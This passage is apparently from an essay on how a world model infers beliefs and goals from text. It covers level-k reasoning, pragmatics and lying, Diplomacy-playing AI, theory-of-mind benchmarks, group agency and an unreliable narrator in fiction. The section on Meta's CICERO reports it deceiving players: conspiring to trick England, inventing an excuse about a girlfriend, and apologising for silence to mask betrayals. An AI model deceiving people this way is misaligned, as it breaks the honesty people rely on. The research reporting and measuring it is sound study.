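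A commenter on the post objects that separating preferences from the rest makes behaviour much easier to describe, as it did in the commuter town. But an efficient model would also store a habit or a fear once if it shaped many actions, so a variable that the model stores separately need not be something the person wants.

### What the data leave open

Suppose the graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, works through several nights and misses the deadline anyway. One explanation is that the student wanted to finish on time but underestimated the work. Another, which Shah and colleagues use as a warning, is that the student enjoys long nights of writing. A helpful system that accepted the second explanation might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

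In practice, an observer could learn more by warning the student that papers usually take twice as long as expected. A student who wanted to finish on time might then start earlier. Real observers see only part of a policy, so some rival explanations still predict different behaviour, and an observer can use more data to choose between them. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats the remaining uncertainty as a range. Many models of the world may fit an agent's past behaviour, and together they limit what it might do in a new setting, though they don't always single out one action.

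Two accounts can match a person's whole policy but differ on what the person wants, and so on what they would do if they planned better. Economists need to answer such questions. Rawat and Rust describe a study that inferred Danish car buyers' preferences from their behaviour under a very high tax on new cars. It concluded that a lower car tax and a higher fuel tax would leave most Danes better off, raise revenue and reduce emissions. If Denmark made the change, economists could use sales figures to check whether the model predicted behaviour correctly, but not whether people were better off. That depends on assuming that people's purchases reflect what they want rather than how they misjudge running costs.

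Bayes' rule shows why more data can't close this gap. Two compatible pairs give every observation the same probability, so

$$\frac{P(p_1, R_1 \mid \text{data})}{P(p_2, R_2 \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(p_1, R_1)}{P(p_2, R_2)}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer considers three accounts of a commuter. The first is a planner heading for the station. The second reverses the signs of both the planner and the goal, so the commuter wants to avoid the station but picks the worst routes for doing so. It takes 3 more bits to describe than the first. The third is a table of turns, which takes 20 more bits than the first. The posterior probabilities are 89%, 11% and about one in a million. The commuter then makes ten turns at junctions the table doesn't yet cover. Both planners predict all ten, while the table needs another 2 bits for each, so its probability falls to about one in a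 trillion. The other two stay at 89% and 11%. The observer is even more certain that the commuter plans routes, but no surer that the commuter wants to reach the station.

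## How much reasoning about other minds does strategic text require?

Someone advertises a used van for £4,000, about £1,000 less than similar vans cost, and adds: "I'm moving to Spain in June. Your mechanic is welcome to look at it first." The seller expects readers to suspect a hidden fault because the price is low, and wants to give them another explanation. In a message to a neighbour who already knew about the move, the seller would leave out the sentence about Spain, although the van, the price and the wish to sell would be the same. To predict the wording, a world model has to track what the seller thinks the reader believes, which takes second-order theory of mind.

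The invitation to the mechanic may involve another layer of reasoning. A reader could suspect that the seller made up the story about Spain to explain the price, and the seller may have foreseen that suspicion. Inverse planning needs only one planner to explain someone walking to a food truck, but here the seller's plan contains a model of the reader, which includes the reader's model of the seller.

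### Counting the steps

Economists measure how far people take such reasoning with a guessing game. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. In the level-k model, a level-0 player doesn't think about the others and picks 50 on average. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0 and picks two-thirds of 50, or 33.3. Level 2 responds to level 1 with 22.2, and level 3 responds to that with 14.8. In general,

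$$s_k = \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^k \times 50.$$

If everyone reasoned without limit, they would all pick 0.

In Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 experiment, many guesses fell near 33 and 22, which suggests one or two steps of reasoning. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (Wang, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar average, 36.56 among 72 students compared with Nagel's 36.73. Each student also wrote a message to persuade a teammate to adopt their number, and research assistants used these messages to judge the depth of reasoning. Eleven students showed no strategic reasoning, and only three identified 0 as the equilibrium.

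Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) let players assume that the others are a mixture of all lower levels. They described the levels with a Poisson distribution and found that an average of about 1.5 steps fits many games. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) considers this distribution the best-supported choice. With an average of 1.5, a level-2 player expects 40% of the others to be at level 0 and 60% at level 1, and so expects an average guess of 40 and picks 26.7. The same distribution puts only about 7% of players above level 3.

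These estimates depend on assumptions about what level-0 players do. In another game that Wang and colleagues ran, ten boxes in a row contain the amounts 19, 18, 17 and so on down to 11, followed by 20. Players receive the amount in the box they choose, plus a bonus if their box is immediately to the left of their opponent's. If level 0 takes the 20, level 1 takes the 11 next to it, level 2 takes the 12, and so on until level 9 takes the 19. Yet 19 was one of the two most popular choices. Eight of the 31 players whose messages showed no strategic reasoning chose it, presumably because it is nearly the largest amount. An observer who assumed that level 0 takes the 20 would have credited these eight with nine levels of reasoning. Similarly, a carefully worded advert may come from a shrewd seller or from one who copied someone else's.

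### Some of the tyres are new

The rational speech act model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, applies this kind of recursion to language. Suppose the van advert says "some of the tyres are new". This is literally true even if all of them are new, so a literal reader who considered "all" and "some but not all" equally likely beforehand would still give each a probability of 50%.

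A writer who wants to be understood prefers whichever true sentence makes a literal reader more likely to believe the right thing. If all the tyres are new, "all" gives that reader a probability of 1 for the truth and "some" gives 1/2, so in the simplest version of the model the writer chooses them in the ratio 2 to 1. If only some are new, "some" is the only true option. A reader who reasons about this writer therefore concludes that

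$$P(\text{all} \mid \text{``some''}) = \frac{1/3}{1/3 + 1} = \frac{1}{4}.$$

If the writer then anticipates this reader, and the next reader anticipates that writer, the probability falls to 1/6. Another round lowers it to 1/8. The first round changes the interpretation most, so a model that stopped after it would capture much of what "some" conveys.

### Lies and chosen evidence

The calculation assumes that the writer wants to inform the reader. But the van seller wants a sale, and would certainly say so if all four tyres were new. "Some" therefore rules out "all" completely, and the reader has reason to suspect that only one is new.

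A seller who is willing to lie must also consider what the reader will find plausible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the van has done 120,000 miles. Claiming 80,000 would add £300 to the price if the reader believed it, and there is a 90% chance of that. Claiming 60,000 would add £600 with a 70% chance, and claiming 20,000 would add £1,200 with a 20% chance. If the seller loses nothing when a lie fails, the expected gains are £270, £420 and £240, so claiming 60,000 is best.

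People seem to make similar trade-offs. In *Designing and Detecting Lies by Reasoning About Other Agents*, Oey, Schachner and Vul (2023) had players draw coloured marbles from a box and report how many had the colour that earned points. An opponent could challenge the report. Players told bigger lies when the box's contents made high numbers plausible. A recursive model in which liars and detectors anticipate each other explained the players' choices better than simpler rules.

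An honest but selective seller is harder to catch. Suppose each of a van's four tyres is equally likely to have any whole-millimetre tread depth from 1 to 8 mm, so a reader expects an average of 4.5 mm. The advert shows one tyre with 5 mm. If the seller picked it at random, the expected average rises to 4.6 mm. But if the seller photographed the best tyre, none of the others has more than 5 mm, and the expected average falls to 3.3 mm, even though the tyre shown has more tread than the reader initially expected.

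In *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2022), participants judged whether a set of hidden sticks was long or short on average, after a contestant with an interest in the answer chose one stick to show them. Weak evidence for one answer moved participants toward the other only if they expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. So a world model that predicts how readers respond to an argument needs to represent what those readers think the writer could have said instead.

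### Models inside models

An interactive POMDP extends the POMDPs used in the food-truck experiments by adding candidate models of the other agent, including that agent's beliefs, to the possible states of the world. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that this makes the number of states explode.

To see how fast, suppose the van is either sound or faulty and everyone rounds probabilities to the nearest tenth. Someone considering $n$ possibilities can then hold $\binom{n+9}{10}$ different beliefs, one for each way to spread ten tenths over the possibilities. A buyer who thinks only about the van has two possibilities and can hold 11 beliefs. A seller who thinks about the van and the buyer's belief has $2 \times 11 = 22$ possibilities and can hold about 44 million beliefs. A buyer who thinks about the van and the seller's belief has about 89 million possibilities and can hold about $10^{73}$ beliefs.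 These counts leave out what either of them wants. Practical systems therefore stop the recursion at a fixed level and consider only a few models of the other agent.

### CICERO and its intended moves

CICERO, Meta's AI system for the board game Diplomacy, is an ambitious attempt to explain strategic messages by what their writers meant to do. In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private, without binding agreements, and then reveal their moves simultaneously. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained CICERO's language model on 12.9 million messages from 40,408 games between people. They labelled each message with an "intent", the moves that the sender and recipient would most likely make if the conversation ended there.

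People lie and change their plans, so the moves that players actually made would have been poor labels. The researchers instead produced labels with a second model, which they trained to predict moves from conversations that seemed honest. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) explains that they chose these conversations by estimating how likely each turn was to provoke a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn", and removing the 5% of turns most likely to do so. To label a message, they gave the model the conversation up to that point, followed by invented messages in which both players confirmed their orders. The labels matched the content of the messages 97% of the time on a small test set, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

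Two expert players then rated messages that three versions of the language model wrote in 126 situations.

| Information given to the model | Fits the board | Fits the plan | High quality | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 61.9% | 76.2% | 20.6% | 8.02 |
| Conversation and board | 84.1% | 83.3% | 29.4% | 7.94 |
| Conversation, board and intended moves | 87.3% | 92.9% | 37.3% | 7.70 |

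Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has for each token, measured here on human-written messages. Adding the intended moves saved 0.044 bits per token, about three times as much as adding the board. Even this small saving overstates how much the intents explain. The model that inferred them had access to the message itself, so the labels could pass on part of its content, and a full description length would also include the bits needed to state the intents. The ratings are better evidence that intended moves help to produce sensible messages. The raters were among the paper's authors, but they didn't know which version had produced each message.

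During play, a planner chose the intended moves. It predicted the other players' moves with the combination of imitation and search that Jacob and colleagues had tested on chess, and took into account that players hadn't seen each other's private conversations. CICERO also estimated how each possible message would change the other players' moves, and discarded messages that would hurt its own position. It didn't model how a message might affect a relationship over the rest of the game. Even so, it averaged a score of 25.8% over 40 online games, compared with 12.4% for its human opponents, and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

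### Was CICERO honest or persuasive?

Bakhtin and colleagues designed CICERO to be largely honest by basing each message on the moves it currently planned to make. *AI Deception* (2023) disputes that CICERO was honest. Playing as France, CICERO conspired with Germany to trick England. Once England believed that France was protecting the North Sea, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack. After a ten-minute technical failure, it gave another player a false excuse about a girlfriend.

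Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped to develop CICERO, describes a subtler pattern in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026). When CICERO planned to betray someone, the filter rejected every honest message as harmful to its position, so it sent nothing. On the next turn, it often apologised for not having seen the other player's message in time, and the player often forgave it. Zijlstra suspects that it had picked up the excuse from human players, who often use it after a silence. If so, the filter and a copied excuse were enough to mislead people without CICERO working out what they would believe.

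In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) measured honesty and persuasion in 24 games between people and copies of CICERO. They counted a player as persuaded if the player made a move that someone had suggested and that the player had not originally planned.

| | CICERO to people | People to people |
|---|---|---|
| Messages that recipients thought were lies | 14.4% | 7.1% |
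| Messages that broke a commitment | 0.76% | 1.5% |
| Attempts at persuasion that succeeded | 10.9% | 21.1% |

CICERO won 20 of the 24 games, so it was much better at winning than at persuading. The players knew they might be talking to a machine, which may explain why they suspected it more often even though it broke fewer commitments. The commitment figures are rough, because only about half of the broken commitments the software flagged were real, and the software couldn't detect when a player betrayed a general promise of alliance.

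Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games in which only copies of CICERO played. Copies that could exchange messages about moves gained about 0.2 more supply centres, the territories that count towards victory, and the margin of error included zero. Copies playing France gained 2.8 more than copies playing Russia. These games are weak evidence of how much talking helps with people, who negotiate differently. But CICERO's success is better evidence for modelling people's plans than for modelling what they believe about each other's beliefs. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) has since provided software for running any language model in the full game, so researchers could repeat the measurements with current models.

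### How deep does a world model need to go?

The result about causal states implies that a world model of human text needs to represent only as many steps of reasoning about other minds as the writers used, even if a perfect strategist would have used more. The guessing games suggest that most people use one or two steps. That estimate may be too low for text, because players of an unfamiliar game have little time to think, while a diplomat may spend days on a note and know its reader well.

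People can also often rely on convention instead of reasoning about other minds. Lombardi and Lenci discuss the sentence "Can you open the window?", which is literally a question about ability. A listener who knows nothing of the speaker's beliefs may still take it as a request, because that reading is conventional. Similarly, sellers may mention a move abroad because other adverts do, and a model could learn the phrase without representing what any seller thinks about readers.

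This works as long as the convention lasts. If fraudsters adopt the story about moving abroad and buyers learn to distrust it, honest sellers have a reason to drop it or to add something that a fraudster wouldn't risk, such as an inspection by the buyer's own mechanic. A model that had only stored the phrase would need new adverts to learn about this change, just as the tables of turns in the commuter town needed new journeys after a road closed. A model with variables for what sellers and buyers think of each other could predict it.

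### Testing language models

Tests of higher-order theory of mind usually use questions like "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" In *Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a language model reconstructs the story as Amy saw it, then as Amy thinks Ben saw it, and so on. Using this method, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 scored 100% on Hi-ToM, a benchmark with questions up to the fourth order.

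*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang et al., 2026) objects that such questions are often easier than they look. If all four people watch each other see the cake go into a cupboard, that one event settles what Amy thinks, what Amy thinks Ben thinks, and so on. The paper therefore counts how many different events are needed to settle the whole chain of beliefs in a question. Only 3 of Hi-ToM's 120 fourth-order questions needed four events. In 85% of the 120, the right answer was also the answer to a simpler question or the object's actual location.

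HopToM, a new benchmark by You and colleagues, makes each added belief depend on a separate event. Four recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 73.5% on first-order questions and 20.0% on fourth-order ones when they answered directly. Lei and colleagues' method raised the fourth-order score to 45.0% on the written stories. With extended reasoning and no special method, the models reached 60.5%, so the 20.0% score partly reflects how little they could work out before answering.

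People found the questions hard too. In a small pilot study, participants who couldn't reread the stories answered about 9% of the fourth- and fifth-order questions correctly. At the fourth order, they scored 41.7% on questions with a shortcut and 6.7% on those without one. Mistakes often came from reasoning through too few levels. When Gemma 4 31B got a fourth-order question wrong, it gave the answer to a shallower question 75% of the time.

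A model can sometimes succeed on HopToM by naming an early location, because the events that determine deeper beliefs always come earlier in the story. You et al. suggest this as one reason GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did slightly better at the fifth order than at the fourth. HopToM also leaves out uncertainty, degrees of trust and beliefs inferred from indirect cues, all of which matter to someone deciding whether to believe an advert.

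Games test whether a model can act on such reasoning, but famous ones appear in training data along with their solutions. In some games, players who reason to different depths also make the same move. If one negotiator claims a share of the goods, the best response is to claim the rest, and the best response to that is to claim the original share, so the claim is the same at levels 0 and 2, where the level is the number of reasoning steps. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, designed or adapted four games in which almost every level up to the tenth leads to a different move. The four models they tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoned accurately up to ten steps when given a description of their opponent's level. Their accuracy fell sharply when they had to infer the level from 30 of the opponent's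 past moves. Most errors came from reasoning for the wrong number of steps, not from choosing a bad response at some step.

*GENSTRAT* (2026) reports a similar difficulty across 50 games. The strongest models had a smaller lead over the weakest in games that reward modelling the opponent, and they fully exploited an opponent's strategy only when they were told what it was. A model that reads the van advert doesn't get that help, because sellers don't state how many steps ahead they are thinking.

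## When is an institution an agent in the explanation?

One seller produced the van advert, but dozens of people may help produce a diplomatic note or a court ruling. Newspapers still report that Washington wants something or that the court believes something. A world model could likewise represent the institution as a single agent, or it could represent the people inside it and the routines they follow.

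Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, imagines someone watching chess on a screen that shows the moves but not who makes them. The viewer would probably first assume that one player is trying to win. After several games, the moves might seem to come from loosely allied organisations, each moving its own pieces by a fixed routine. They might also seem to come from several players who bargain over every move, one of whom lets the team lose a knight because this makes his own rook more important. Allison applies all three ideas to governments. The unitary-actor model treats a country as one agent, the organisational-process model treats it as a collection of devices, and the governmental-politics model treats it as many agents with different goals.

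### The blockade of Cuba

On 14 October 1962, an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy announced a naval blockade on 22 October, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed six days later to remove the missiles.

On the unitary-actor model, the United States wanted the missiles gone without a nuclear war, and a blockade was the best of six options. It was firmer than a protest and less dangerous than an air strike, it left the next move to Khrushchev, and it took place where the US Navy was strongest. An analyst builds this explanation by imagining being the country, then checks the result against official statements, government papers and what the country did.

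The organisational-process model explains details that this account leaves out, such as the date of the flight over western Cuba. Officials decided on 4 October to send a plane, but ten days passed before a successful flight, partly because the CIA and the Air Force both wanted to fly it. The model also explains why Kennedy gave up his first preference, a "surgical" strike on the missiles alone. The Air Force had classified the missiles as mobile, so it planned for as many as 500 sorties and would not guarantee that a smaller attack would work. Civilian experts found a week later that moving the missiles would take six days. Explanations like these require records of how particular organisations work, and Allison points out that few people had studied this.

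The governmental-politics model explains how advisers who disagreed settled on the blockade. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, feared nuclear war. The president's brother, Robert Kennedy, compared a surprise air strike to Pearl Harbor. When the speechwriter Theodore Sorensen joined them in backing the blockade, it had the support of the advisers the president trusted most. Documents seldom record such bargaining, so the analyst has to interview many of the participants before their memories fade.

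A unitary-actor explanation could be that the United States chose the blockade because it falsely believed that a small air strike would fail. But to predict that false belief, a world model would still need to represent the Air Force and its classification.

The models differ more clearly on the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. The American naval commander there had received a war warning and reports that Japanese embassies were destroying their codes. Allison argues that a competent unitary actor would have moved the fleet out of the harbour, patrolled the island from the air, staffed the warning centre and alerted the Army. The Navy did none of this and operated on 7 December much as it had on 6 December. Allison picked this example knowing the outcome, so it illustrates the organisational model but doesn't test it.

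### What the archives changed

On 27 October, Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American Jupiter missiles from Turkey in exchange for the removal of the Soviet missiles in Cuba, as Bernstein explains in *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*. Only about half of his top advisers knew. Allison's unitary-actor account gives good reasons why the United States would not offer this trade, since the Soviets might have demanded more and European allies might have felt abandoned. It can also explain the deal, because secrecy avoided most of these problems. But a model that explains both a refusal and an acceptance so easily would not have predicted either with much confidence.

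Historians have also revised the goals they attribute to the Soviet side. In his 1971 book on the crisis, Allison suggested that Khrushchev mainly wanted a bargaining chip to get Western forces out of Berlin. According to Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, this explanation has almost disappeared, and the strongest motives now appear to be defending Cuba and narrowing the American lead in nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive notes that files on Operation Mongoose, a covert American campaign against Fidel Castro's government, supported the view that Khrushchev wanted to defend Cuba. Morgan's other candidates include Khrushchev's need for a political success and his resentment of the missiles in Turkey, personal motives that a different Soviet leader might not have had.

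Other records support the organisational-process model. During the crisis, an American U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace, the United States test-launched a long-range missile from California, and a Soviet submarine captain apparently came close to using a nuclear torpedo. Bernstein stresses that neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev controlled these events. Soviet military files released in 2022, which the Wilson Center describes in *Blundering on the Brink*, contain complaints that equipment was corroding in the tropical climate. Moscow did not act on these complaints until August.

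Allison's account of the events that all three models had to explain was also partly wrong. He describes Soviet ships stopping as they approached the blockade on 24 October. According to a History News Network review of a book by the journalist Michael Dobbs, naval intelligence logs show that the ships had turned back the day before.

Better records have therefore changed what needs explaining more than they have shown which model explains it best. Allison's models are stated in words and assign no probabilities, so nobody can compare their description lengths.

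### Three judges and a retrial

Some philosophers argue that certain groups have judgements of their own, which differ from those of their members. Philip Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) uses the example of three judges who must decide whether to grant a retrial. The law requires one if and only if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or someone forced the defendant to confess.

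| | Inadmissible evidence? | Forced confession? | Retrial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | Yes |
| Judge B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judge C | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

In the discursive dilemma, each judge is consistent, but a majority rejects each ground for a retrial and a majority still supports holding one. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2001) proves that changing the size of the majority required doesn't solve the problem. No rule always gives a group complete and consistent judgements if it accepts any consistent views from the members, counts every member equally, and treats every proposition in the same way.

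The table is enough to prove this for three judges. Under such a rule, the court's answer to any question can depend only on the number of votes in favour. Each ground for a retrial has one vote, and so does "no retrial". If one vote is enough, the court accepts both grounds but refuses the retrial, which contradicts the law. If one vote isn't enough, the court rejects both grounds and also rejects "no retrial", so it has to grant one, which contradicts the law too.

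A court can stay consistent by voting only on the grounds for a retrial and letting the verdict follow, but it may then refuse a retrial that two of its three judges favour. Pettit takes such cases as evidence that a group can have a mind of its own.

This conclusion doesn't follow for a world model that only has to explain the verdict. The judges' six votes on the grounds and the court's procedure completely determine the refusal, even though it is not a simple count of their views about a retrial. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports the first empirical test of the argument and finds no break between the attitudes of groups and those of their members. It concludes that the dilemma shows how to design institutions, not what exists.

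Treating the court as an agent can also hide what its members are doing. If Judge A cares mostly about the verdict, A can vote that the confession was forced without believing it was. That ground then has two votes, and the court grants the retrial. An observer who models only the court's reasoning would conclude that the court found evidence of a forced confession, while one who models the judges could consider that A voted strategically.

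### Is Congress a "they" or an "it"?

Methodological individualism is the view that explanations of social events should ultimately refer to what individual people believe, want and do. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle applied a version of it to legislatures in 1992, arguing that Congress is a "they", not an "it", so no single intent lies behind its laws.

Majority voting supports this objection. Suppose three members must choose among cutting taxes, building roads and paying off debt. One prefers them in that order. Another prefers roads, then debt, then taxes, and the last prefers debt, then taxes, then roads. A majority prefers taxes to roads, roads to debt, and debt to taxes. No utility function can rank the options this way. If the members first vote between taxes and roads, and then between the winner and debt, debt wins. If they start with roads and debt, taxes win. To explain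 the outcome, a model needs the members' preferences and the order of the votes.

The objection is weaker for companies, because a chief executive usually has the authority to settle such disagreements. Even where the objection holds, the explanation can still refer to goals, because the members can have them.

Poole and Rosenthal (1983), in *A Spatial Model for Legislative Roll Call Analysis*, inferred such goals from recorded votes. Their method, NOMINATE, gives every legislator an ideal point, the position of the outcome that legislator would like best, and gives each vote a "yea" position and a "nay" position. As Voteview's *Notes on the NOMINATE Model* (2006) set it out, legislator $i$'s utility from the yea outcome of vote $j$ is

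$$U_{ijy} = \beta \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k w_k^2\,(X_{ik} - O_{jky})^2\right) + \varepsilon_{ijy}.$$

$X_{ik}$ is the legislator's ideal point on dimension $k$, and $O_{jky}$ is the position of the yea outcome. The weights $w_k$ set how much each dimension matters, and $\beta$ sets how much positions matter compared with the random term $\varepsilon_{ijy}$. The legislator votes for the outcome with the higher utility. In the 1983 version, the probability of each vote follows the same noisy-choice formula that inverse planning uses. In an example with one dimension, $\beta = 15$ and $w = 0.5$, a legislator at 0 chooses between a yea outcome at 0.2 and a nay outcome at 0.8. The utilities without the random term are 14.9 and 13.8, so the legislator votes yea with a probability of 75%.

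In Poole and Rosenthal's later work on the whole history of Congress, a one-dimensional model correctly classifies about 83% of individual votes, and a two-dimensional model about 85%. Guessing that everyone votes with the winning side would be right roughly two-thirds of the time. The comparison favors the model, because it estimates each legislator's position, or ideal point, from the same votes it classifies. An ideal point may also reflect pressure from voters or party leaders, not only what the legislator wants. But one or two numbers per person capture most of the pattern without assuming that Congress as a whole has a goal.

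### Hunting together

Sometimes it does help to represent a group as an agent, even when everyone accepts that only individuals exist. Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019), in *Theory of Minds*, extended inverse planning to teams. Each member plans as though a single "team-agent" controlled everyone on the team and wanted to maximise their total reward:

$$Q^J(s,a_J) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a_J)\left(\sum_{j \in J} R_j + \gamma \max_{a'_J} Q^J(s',a'_J)\right)$$

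$J$ is the team, $a_J$ is what its members do together in situation $s$, and $T$ is the probability that this leads to situation $s'$. $R_j$ is member $j$'s immediate reward, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Each member then carries out their own part of the joint plan. An observer uses Bayes' rule to compare the hypothesis that $J$ is acting as a team with others, such as two people cooperating against a third.

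In the experiments, 37 people watched three hunters move around a grid with two stags and two hares. A hunter could catch a hare alone for 1 point, but catching a stag took at least two hunters, who shared 20 points. At three points in each of nine scenes, participants rated which pairs were cooperating. The model's inferences closely matched theirs, and one move was often enough to reveal a team. In one scene, a hunter seemed to be following another towards a stag but then turned towards a hare, and both the participants and the model stopped seeing them as a team. The model's predictions of the next move also correlated with people's predictions at above 0.7, and it did better than a level-k model without joint planning.

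Hunters who cooperate in these scenes also move towards the same place, so people may have looked only for that. Shum and colleagues propose scenes with doors and buttons to rule this out. They also acknowledge that the method scales poorly, because the number of ways to divide people into teams grows from five for three hunters to 115,975 for ten people.

### Changing the staff

Institutions often outlast everyone in them, unlike a hunting party, whose members stay the same throughout a hunt. This suggests that a collective agent belongs in the explanation if modeling the institution with one set of goals predicts its conduct across staff changes in fewer bits than modeling its members separately.

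Suppose, with invented numbers, that a board has nine members, who all leave together after 100 decisions. Stating the board's goals takes 400 bits, and recording each decision then takes 0.8 bits. Alternatively, an observer can describe the voting rule in 50 bits and each member in 30, and then record each decision in only 0.5 bits. The table shows the total bits for each method.

| Boards so far | One set of goals throughout | Separate member models | New goals for each board |
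|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 480 | 370 | 480 |
| 2 | 560 | 690 | 960 |
| 5 | 800 | 1,650 | 2,400 |

If the goals last, the collective agent gives the shorter explanation from the second board onward. If each board brings its own goals, the member models stay ahead. In general, let $n$ members serve together for $d$ decisions, let each take $m$ bits to describe, and let knowing them save $s$ bits per decision. When the goals last, the collective agent eventually wins if

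$$nm > ds.$$

Here, 270 is greater than 30. If each board made 1,000 decisions, knowing its members would save 300 bits, and the member models would stay shorter. So the same institution can look like an agent to someone who reads a few of its announcements and like a group of individuals to someone who has the minutes of every meeting.

Routines can also survive changes of staff. Franklin Roosevelt complained that trying to change the Navy was like punching a feather bed, which ended up as it had been before. An observer needs to see circumstances change, as well as staff, to distinguish a goal from a routine, as in the comparison of agents and devices. An institution with a lasting goal should find new ways to achieve it when circumstances change, whereas the Navy at Pearl Harbor kept to its routines.

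Congress does not meet the test for an agent with lasting goals. Poole and Rosenthal found that most members' positions change little during their careers, so Congress shifts mainly when new members replace old ones. Describing the United States as a single agent also works poorly after the missile crisis, at least for Kennedy's secret deal, because Lyndon Johnson became president in 1963 without knowing about it. Bernstein wonders whether Johnson would have been more willing to negotiate over Vietnam had he known that Kennedy had compromised.

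The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, is a harder case. Richard Clarida, Jordi Galí and Mark Gertler estimated in 2000 that it raised interest rates by 0.83 percentage points for each extra point of expected inflation under the three chairmen from 1960 to mid-1979, and by 2.15 points under the next two, Paul Volcker and Alan Greenspan. Those estimates suggest that the bank's goals changed with its staff. But Athanasios Orphanides reported in 2004 that the response to expected inflation was similar in both periods when measured using the forecasts officials had at the time. In the 1970s, officials had greatly overestimated how much spare capacity the economy had, and they kept interest rates low in order to use it. An observer who allows for this mistaken belief may need only one set of goals to explain both periods, instead of two.

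Forecasting systems already predict what institutions do. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson (December 2026) reports that the ten best bots nearly matched a team of ten professional forecasters on questions from May to August 2026 on the website Metaculus. Typical questions in the spring round, which resolved between January and May, were how many cars Tesla would deliver and whether OpenAI would file to go public by a certain date. Good forecasts don't reveal how the bots represent companies. A bot could forecast Tesla's deliveries by adjusting the previous quarter's figure, by reasoning about what Tesla's managers want, or by treating Tesla as one agent with a sales target. Researchers could try to find out which by telling the bot that the chief executive had resigned and seeing whether its forecast changed.

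## Whose mind explains a story?

In fiction, one writer writes the words of many characters, and a world model has to infer whose mind accounts for which words.

Ring Lardner's "Haircut" (1925) is a good test (reprinted in full in Sexton and Soles, *Ring Lardner (1885–1933)*). Whitey, a small-town barber, entertains a new customer with memories of Jim Kendall, the late town joker. Jim sent strangers anonymous postcards hinting that their wives were unfaithful. He promised his children a trip to the circus and never turned up. When Julie Gregg rejected him, he forced his way into her house and grabbed her. Later he lured her out at night by imitating the voice of Doc Stair, whom she loved, and his friends chased her home, jeering. Paul Dickson, who had injured his head as a child and adored Julie, told Doc about it. A few days later Paul went duck shooting with Jim and shot him dead. Doc,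 who was also the coroner, ruled it an accident.

In the last paragraph, Whitey calls Jim a "sucker" for lending his gun to a beginner, "let alone a half-wit". He admits it probably served Jim right, says the town misses him, and finishes, "He certainly was a card! Comb it wet or dry?"

### Who is behind the barber's words?

The table gives one reading of this paragraph. The entries for Paul and Doc are the most open to dispute.

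| | Wants | Believes | Accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring Lardner | To sell a story | Magazines will pay well for one | The existence of the paragraph |
| The implied author | Readers to see through Whitey | Jim was cruel, and his death was no accident | The question about combing straight after a death |
| Whitey | To amuse a customer | Jim was good at heart and died through carelessness | "Sucker", "card" and the dialect |
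| Jim | Laughs at other people's expense | Paul is harmless | "Half-wit", Jim's word for Paul (Whitey's was "silly") |
| Paul | To punish Jim | Jim doesn't deserve to live | The death itself |
| Doc Stair | To protect Julie and Paul | Paul may have meant it | The official verdict, which Whitey accepts |

Lardner had not written a short story for nearly three years. The Library of America (2013) suggests that he started again because the editor of *Cosmopolitan* offered him $3,000 each for six stories or $3,500 each for twelve, though he sent "Haircut" to another magazine. The money helps explain why "Haircut" exists, but it explains hardly any of the words in it.

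The critic Wayne Booth introduced the term "implied author" in 1961 for the picture of the author that readers get from a work. In *What Every Novelist Needs to Know about Narrators*, he calls this figure a "second self", distinct from the "real man". The two can differ considerably. According to the living handbook of narratology's *Implied Author* (2013), Tolstoy was much less convinced of many ideas than his late works suggest, and Dostoevsky's late novels show a deep understanding of ideologies that he attacked as a journalist.

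Critics object that the implied author is only something readers construct, with no voice and no power to act. That is a good reason not to count it as another agent. But a world model that has to predict both Dostoevsky's novels and his journalism may still need a variable for a work's values, separate from the one for its writer's values. A model could not distinguish these two sets of values from a single anonymous story.

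Booth also defined the unreliable narrator as one who does not speak or act in accordance with the norms of the work. James Phelan later refined this, as Shen (2011) explains in *Unreliability*. Narrators report, interpret and evaluate, and they can do each wrongly or insufficiently. Whitey seems to report events accurately, but he evaluates Jim wrongly and fails to interpret the shooting.

### Minds inside a mind

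Andreas's model of text has one set of beliefs and desires behind each utterance, although Andreas also claims that language models represent other agents mentioned in a text. A story needs several sets, one inside another:

$$p(A)\; p(V \mid A)\; p(N, C \mid V)\; p(E \mid C, V)\; p(U \mid N, E, V)$$

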